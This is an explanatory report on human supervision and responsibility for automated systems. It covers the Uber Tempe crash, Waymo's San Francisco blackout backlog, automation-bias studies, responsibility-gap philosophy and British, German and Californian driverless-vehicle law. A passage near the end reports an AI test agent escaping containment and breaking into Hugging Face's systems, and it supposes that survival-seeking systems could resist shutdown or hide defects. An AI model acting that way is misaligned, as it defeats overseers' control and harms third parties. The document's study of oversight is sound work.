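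Only Vasquez was left to intervene. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

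They also found a company that had relied on its supervisors without supporting them:

- Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.
- Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, they had caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.
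- The division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber could therefore have predicted that an operator would break the rule Vasquez broke, even if the operator knew the rule, as she did.

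### Who was prosecuted

Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a short letter that did not explain the finding. She returned the case for further review, and Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and that her lawyer argued a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The defence also said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played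 on another phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

Commentators often call Vasquez a moral crumple zone, meaning someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. The label only partly fits, because she had a clear view and several seconds to act. But a person who spends hours just watching a car drive itself is likely to look away eventually, and only Uber could have changed that arrangement.

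### One supervisor and many vehicles

Employing one person per vehicle removes much of the saving from automation, so companies want each person to support many vehicles. Suppose one remote supervisor looks after 40 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The supervisor then receives 20 requests per hour, which take 40 minutes to handle, and is busy two thirds of the time.

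In practice, requests arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as ρs ÷ 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and s is the time per request. For 40 vehicles, the average wait is about two minutes. With 54 vehicles, about a third more, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to about nine minutes.

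The formula also assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. If something affects all 40 at once, the supervisor has 80 minutes of work and doesn't look at the last vehicle's request for 78 minutes.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests and give advice, but they do not watch each car continuously or drive it remotely. Sharing requests among 70 people smooths out random peaks, but it helps much less when the whole fleet needs assistance. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at once and each answer took two minutes, clearing the queue would take about 86 minutes.

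### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and stayed where it was until the agent answered.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a spike and a backlog formed. The checks had worked for a few cars but caused congestion when many cars requested them at the same time.

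In early January the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked how many cars had stopped and for how long. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative declined to say, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total included stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

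Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's count of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 pm, after the suspension. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

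At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation that had caused the power cut found a stopped Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Another stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. The city acknowledges that it can't use its records to cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Dispatchers trying to report blocked streets also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. 911 calls that day were about 40% above average.

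Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies partly support him. The company now receives an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo also told a city hearing in March that it had improved staffing for major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

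These changes deal with dark traffic lights, but the next problem may be different. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked the state for tougher standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Do reviewers catch a computer's mistakes?

An official who checks an algorithm's recommendation about a benefit or a loan has more time than a driver does. Many governments rely on this kind of check. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for it. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement.

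Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. First, research suggests that people cannot do what these policies require, because they often accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Second, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes the algorithms seem safe. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could proceed.

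Newer experiments mostly support his doubts. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. They saw cases individually, and discrimination is hard to detect that way because it shows up in the pattern across many cases.

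Training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that received correct advice. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but some evidently did not notice the errors. The trial was small, and it had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

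Undue deference to advice may not be specific to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to the same advice from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). This is somewhat reassuring about computers, but it does not show that people properly check advice from either source.

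### When supervision works

Supervisors sometimes rescue a failing system. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas airliner sent false data to the flight computers, which twice pitched the aircraft's nose down off the coast of Western Australia. More than a hundred people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed safely. At 37,000 feet they had room to recover. They could feel the dive and compare several instruments, they had trained for emergencies, and they needed no one else's approval to act.

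Time is the hardest condition to add later. When a supervisor has too little time, the vehicle has to deal with the immediate danger itself. Uber accepted this after the Tempe crash: it stopped suppressing emergency braking, kept Volvo's system switched on, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

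A supervisor also needs information from outside the system they supervise. If the same faulty sensor feeds both the controller and the screen, the person watching the screen will see nothing wrong. A separate gauge or a laboratory sample lets them check the reading on the screen. In a benefits office, the claimant's own payslips serve the same purpose. Reviewers looking for discrimination need figures for whole groups of applicants, since no single file will show it.

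It also helps if the supervisor is good at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. This is a problem for supervision because operators usually automate the tasks that the machine does better. A reviewer can still be useful for a narrower job, such as spotting cases outside the system's operating limits.

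Supervisors need practice to stay able to step in. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or simulator training where manual control is impractical, and noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because real failures are so rare. San Francisco has asked regulators to require similar practice from robotaxi companies, which would have to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with the city in discussion exercises and, if the city asks, on the road.

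The supervisor's job should be one that a person can keep doing. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the road association PIARC, advises designers to keep people neither overloaded nor bored. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the supervisor looks away for several seconds. These measures cost money, which is why Uber had removed some of that protection before the crash.

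Supervisors also need the authority to stop a service without being punished for a false alarm. Uber's later rules let any employee request a halt to testing for safety reasons. In a benefits office, this authority might let a caseworker pause a deduction while checking it, instead of only adding a note to the file.

Operators can measure how well human supervisors catch errors. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine, which keeps the screeners alert and lets the airports record how many they catch. An agency could similarly plant known errors among the recommendations its reviewers see, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. The detection rate would be the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

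## Does automation leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

A responsibility gap seems to open when the supervisor had no time to act, the developer could not have predicted the failure and the operator followed every rule. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let us assign and how much people firmly intuit that we should assign. A lightning strike can kill someone without leaving a gap, because few people think anyone should answer for it.

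### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He began with ordinary machines, for which responsibility usually follows the operating manual. The manual lists what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the person using it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list what a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. In outline, Matthias argued:

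1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so the people who make and run it cannot predict or control some of its actions.
3. Supervision often cannot restore that control, because the machine is too fast, has information the supervisor lacks, or works where no expert is available.
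4. Therefore, for a growing number of machine actions, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

His example for the second premise is a set of lifts in an office building. The software learns by trial and error, keeping whatever shortens the average wait. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Errors like this are part of how the software learns, so the manufacturer cannot remove them all without stopping it from adapting.

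Matthias thought that society had to either give up such machines or face the responsibility gap, and that giving them up was unrealistic. His second premise is strongest for systems that keep learning after installation.

Matthias also described a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. So even he does not always consider the absence of a culprit a problem, which makes his conclusion less alarming. He seems to worry that learning machines will make such occasional misfortunes routine.

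Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not misidentified them, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. His argument has three premises:

1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can normally bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
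2. For deaths that an autonomous weapon chooses to cause, the candidates are its designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself.
3. None of them can justly bear that responsibility.

He concluded that using such weapons is wrong. In his view, the more a machine's actions come from its own reasoning, the less fair it is to hold its designers or commander responsible for them, and we cannot meaningfully punish the machine itself. His first premise rests on respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. That premise is harder to apply to a tram or a water main. Societies already accept some fatal road and rail accidents for which nobody is to blame.

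### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, which opens when everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. Suppose one company builds the controller for a power grid, a second trains its model, a third supplies the weather data and a fourth installs the controller. If the combination causes a blackout that none of them could have foreseen, each may be able to say truthfully that its own part was sound.

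It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm even when no learning software is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. A gas utility with paper files could have the same problem. A clerk records a leak under the wrong street, an inspector signs a pile of forms without noticing the error, and a manager postpones repairs in what seems to be a quiet area. If a house then explodes, each person's mistake seems too small to justify blaming that person for the explosion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI makes this problem worse, because it adds contributors and makes their combined effect harder to foresee.

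Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people can explain to one another what they did and why. A gap appears when the people using a system cannot do this because its workings are opaque, its developer keeps them secret, or nobody has set aside time to discuss them. For example, a water utility's supervisor may be unable to tell a hospital why the controller lowered its water pressure overnight. The supervisor may have done nothing wrong, but neither the supervisor nor the hospital can learn much from the conversation.

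Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify their conduct to citizens, courts or parliaments, who can question them and impose consequences. Before automation, a case officer in a benefits office met the claimant and had some discretion. Automation moves much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts the public never sees, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not disclose why their software had failed.

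Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote good results. People can fall short of it in two ways. Some do not recognise the duty, as when a manager sincerely believes that safety is another department's concern. Others recognise it but cannot act on it. For example, an engineer may know that a grid controller needs another winter of tests but lack the authority to delay its launch. The word "gap" is imprecise for these cases, since a manager who ignores an obvious duty may well deserve blame.

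Closing one gap can leave the others open. Paying the victims of the blackout would not explain why it happened, and making the software's outputs explainable would not give the engineer the authority to delay a launch. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore favour designing the whole organisation for meaningful human control, so that someone understands both the system and their own responsibility before anything goes wrong.

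### When the nearest person takes the blame

After many accidents, people quickly blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person at the controls to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person at the controls takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over the technology.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clog accidentally stopped the flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Someone had forgotten to reopen the backup water valves after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed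 that they were closed.

The control-room staff also lacked a direct reading of the water level, although the automatic system received one. They had to infer the level from a separate tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems at the plant, yet also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the staff made serious mistakes. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money. The designers had given the staff a control room that made the problem very hard to diagnose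 correctly.

Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and the computer stopped enforcing the limits that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

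The controls made his mistake harder to correct. The two pilots at times moved their sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's movements. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the sensor data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the data valid again and brought the warning back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

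French investigators listed several causes, including training and the design of the warnings, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that certification encourages this focus on pilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the equipment has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to have failed.

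Courts can later shift the blame, as a Paris appeals court did in May 2026 when it convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Newsday (2026) reports that the case against Air France concerned its failure to train pilots for iced sensors, and the case against Airbus its failure to warn airlines urgently enough about the faults. The court's wording goes further than Elish does because it assigns no blame to the pilots.

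The conviction is not final. Both companies announced appeals, and Airbus's *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often people misplace blame in this way. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer, even though a technician had operated the machine each time. Investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard about them, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which someone visible had some chance to act.

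The underlying mistake is to treat the nearest cause of a harm as the most blameworthy one. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, warn against this and against the opposite reaction, criticising guidance from England's health service that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Investigators who cannot discuss causes will struggle to prevent further accidents.

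### A collision that everyone tried to prevent

In other accidents nobody seems to deserve blame, even after a careful investigation. Suppose instead that the driverless bus that knocks down the cyclist has clean sensors. Its developer spent years testing the system in rain and darkness, an outside laboratory checked the results, and the regulator approved the route. On a wet evening, a shop sign reflects off the road and onto the cyclist's cape in a pattern that no test included. The software classifies her as part of the reflection, and the supervisor has less than a second to react. Over the year, the driverless buses have injured fewer people than the human drivers they replaced.

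Matthias's argument implies a gap here, because nobody could have predicted this failure. Several philosophers reply that people have more control than he and Sparrow allow. Sven Nyholm (2018) disputes Matthias's second premise, that control slips away from people. He describes automated vehicles as partners in a collaboration that humans lead, since humans set the goals, monitor performance and can update or withdraw the software. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) and Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, reject Sparrow's third premise, that nobody can justly be held responsible for what the weapon does. Himmelreich argues that officers can control a harm through their command over the weapon, and Schieman argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to determine who is to blame.

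These replies usefully identify the bus company and the developer as the parties in control. But Matthias's first premise requires knowledge as well as control, and nobody at either company knew about the reflection.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that general knowledge of a risk is sometimes enough for culpability. A manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that its behaviour is too unpredictable can be culpable for that decision, even if the particular crash came as a surprise. Here, the company knew that some failures remained, as they do in every vehicle. Whether it should have waited depends on the size of the remaining risk, which in this version was smaller than the risk from human drivers.

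Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, because he thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. In effect, he rejects the idea that Matthias's first premise applies to every kind of responsibility. The company can owe the cyclist an explanation, an apology and a software fix without deserving blame. That seems right, but it does not affect the narrower claim about culpability.

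Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody is culpable in some such cases, but they reject Sparrow's first premise, that this makes the technology wrong. Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and societies accept this. They think a society should reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person, with a tolerance for failure as low as is technically feasible. The bus could meet that test if it improved safety overall without increasing the danger to cyclists.

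Peter Königs (2022) also doubts that responsibility gaps matter much. He asks those who worry about them to specify more clearly when the gaps occur, and argues that the main concerns, about bad consequences and justice in war, are weaker than they appear.

John Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some gaps. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or harms someone, and whoever chooses may feel guilty for years. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare them that guilt. The argument doesn't apply to the bus, which failed to detect someone. It better fits a controller that must cut power to one of two districts during a shortage. But people still wrote the rules for choosing a district, and a utility could use the machine to avoid explaining those rules to the people who lose power.

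*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams that resembles the cyclist's. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him, but we expect him to feel terrible, and perhaps to apologise to the family and try to console them. Harm that is nobody's fault is an old and tolerable problem. The bus adds a newer one because it has no driver to respond in this way, and a letter from the company may be a poor substitute.

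So in this invented case nobody is culpable, and Simpson and Müller are right that this alone is no reason to ban the bus. Real investigators have a harder task because they must first establish whether everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges but not for AI, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. They also worry that engineers would set the tolerance for failure themselves and could honestly conclude that they had done enough. In medical negligence cases, courts have become less willing to rely only on doctors to judge other doctors, and similar caution seems sensible here.

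### Holding the machine responsible

If no person deserves blame, one response is to hold the machine itself responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses punishing machines, and in 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering "electronic personhood" as a legal status for some robots. This status could make compensation simpler to arrange, but it would not make the machine deserve blame.

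Porter and colleagues describe the standard view that AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot have moral duties. Philosophers give different reasons for this view, such as that machines lack consciousness, understanding, or motives of their own. Porter and colleagues add that talk of transferring responsibility to a machine can help people and institutions avoid their own responsibility.

Tollon reaches a similar conclusion by asking when anger is appropriate. We excuse a lorry driver because of his circumstances, even though he can deserve blame, but we exempt a small child because the child cannot yet deserve it. Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt, like the child. Passers-by may be furious at a driverless bus, but in his view the bus is not a fitting target for their anger, and this does not weaken our reasons for holding people responsible.

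DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes a more practical argument that does not depend on whether machines are conscious. We trust an engineer with a control room partly because the engineer knows, before acting, that misconduct could lead to the loss of a job or licence. An AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after an accident, but as a repair rather than a punishment. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry, because the consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system, never on the component that selected the action.

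A system that can predict the consequences of its actions still does not suffer them. Developers might one day build systems that care about their own survival, so that threats would deter them, but DeBardeleben thinks such systems could resist being switched off or hide their defects.

DeBardeleben opens his paper with an incident from July 2026, in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben objects to calling the agent "rogue", because it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such requests, and relied on containment that failed. He concludes that organisations should govern such systems as they govern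 the reliability of critical infrastructure, not as moral actors. This means limiting what a system can change, keeping its actions reversible, and having something other than the system check them.

### Holding the company responsible

Companies are better candidates for responsibility than machines. They can own property, sign contracts and face prosecution, and their directors can change how they work. French courts have recently convicted companies, as in the Flight 447 ruling. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September a Paris court also convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people.

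The moral basis for blaming a company is less clear. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's responsibility as the combined responsibility of its members. On that view, a company cannot be to blame for a harm when none of its members did anything wrong. Christian List and Philip Pettit, among others, argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right, because its procedures let it form judgements and act on them. Their view more easily explains how a company could deserve blame for a bad procedure that no single employee designed. It does less to explain how the careful bus company could deserve blame, since its procedures were good.

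Punishment may also have little effect on a large company. French courts fined Air France, Airbus and Swiftair 225,000 euros each, which was the maximum in the Flight 447 case. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on that flight, told reporters that he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

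DeBardeleben accepts that companies should be liable but points out that liability mostly takes effect after the harm. A possible fine gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not stop a controller from taking a dangerous shortcut, so the company has to set limits and checks that work before the system acts. He concedes that critics could call this ordinary operational safety under a new name, and replies that ordinary controls are what is needed.

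His proposal is persuasive as a way to prevent accidents, though he argues by analogy with existing engineering practice and offers no measurements of how well it works. It also does not replace accountability. Even if reliability engineers recorded the cyclist's injury as one failure in several million kilometres, and that rate were excellent, the company would still owe her an account of what happened.

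## Who answers for driverless cars, trains, aircraft and ships?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket, because tickets for moving violations had to go to a driver and the car had none. Traffic law also requires drivers to obey signals, stay sober, keep a lookout, stop after a crash and help anyone who is hurt. When software drives, lawmakers have to give each of these duties to someone else or accept that nobody has it.

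### Britain's self-driving entity and user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test of whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with no one monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that relies on a watchful person, the arrangement that failed in Tempe, cannot pass, and the person at the wheel is still legally the driver.

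The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that passes, but only for stated places and circumstances. Ministers must first draw up safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, most likely its manufacturer or software developer. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. A single violation, such as running a red light, gives the transport secretary legal grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Suspicion is enough for a temporary suspension while officials investigate. They can also fine the company or order it to put things right. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles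 Act 2024*, such orders can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" to road users.

Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over on request. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone who is in a position to control the car but is not doing so while the system drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. For most other purposes they count as the driver, so they still need a licence and must be sober. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car they choose to leave. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which will often depend on data from the car.

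If the car approaches roadworks it cannot handle, for example, it issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over within a set time. The user-in-charge, including one with a disability, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving safely and legally. If nobody takes over, it must give another alert and deal with the situation safely, such as by stopping. The user's immunity ends when the time runs out, unless the offence results from the car's failure to handle the situation safely.

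The length of that period therefore matters a lot, and the Act sets no minimum. A few seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers in the simulator studies. The Act does protect people who take over after the car has created a problem, as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. For such journeys, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. One company could be both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator.

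The Act's toughest penalties are for misleading the regulator. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds required information, commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A senior manager who consents to it also commits the offence. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

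Most of this is not yet in effect. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. These were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry group ITS UK supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. Carrilho, who summarised the Act that month, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Until then, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

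The government has moved faster on a separate permit for passenger services, announcing in 2025 that pilot schemes could begin in spring 2026. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for giving consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with emergency services.

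### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a complete set of rules for longer. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved, and a 2022 regulation adds the technical details. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can drive itself in these areas and bring itself to a safe stop. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operator, must maintain it and make sure someone serves as its technical supervisor.

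The technical supervisor is an individual who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way round is across a solid white line, the vehicle stops, suggests crossing the line and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge whether this is safe. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre itself and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. This resembles Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ranking of reasons, because an immediate instruction gives way to the more general aim of protecting people.

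A person can do this job because the supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously or react within two seconds, and has time to think once the vehicle has stopped. The supervisor does need a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

The supervisor can still be held liable, because German law has no equivalent of the British immunity. If a supervisor approves a manoeuvre using camera images that do not show a motorcyclist, the ordinary law of negligence applies to that decision. Whether blame would be fair depends on what the images showed and how many other vehicles needed a decision at the time.

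Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on a trial basis. Someone who steers a car from a control centre is legally its driver, with a driver's duties, whereas a technical supervisor is not.

### California's notices to companies

California regulates driverless car companies mainly through permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to state the operating limits of its cars and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case and prove that it could pay damages.

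The legislature had already voted to close the legal gap exposed by the U-turn in San Bruno. Under AB 1777, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" with the time, place and alleged violation. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours unless the DMV sets another deadline. The company can dispute it, and a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe.

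The DMV adopted the necessary regulations in April 2026, and the law took effect on 1 July. The notice is not a fine, and critics told the trucking magazine Land Line that the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives one or fails to report it. Parking tickets, by contrast, go to the car's owner. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 each. A Waymo that parks illegally can therefore cost the company more than one that runs a red light, unless the DMV acts on the notice.

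The DMV now has more ways to act. It can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive, according to its announcement, reproduced in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials declare an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

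*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports an additional penalty for blockages of more than 30 minutes. The ambulance delay during the San Francisco power cut was longer than that.

| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer for the design, the keeper for upkeep and use | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
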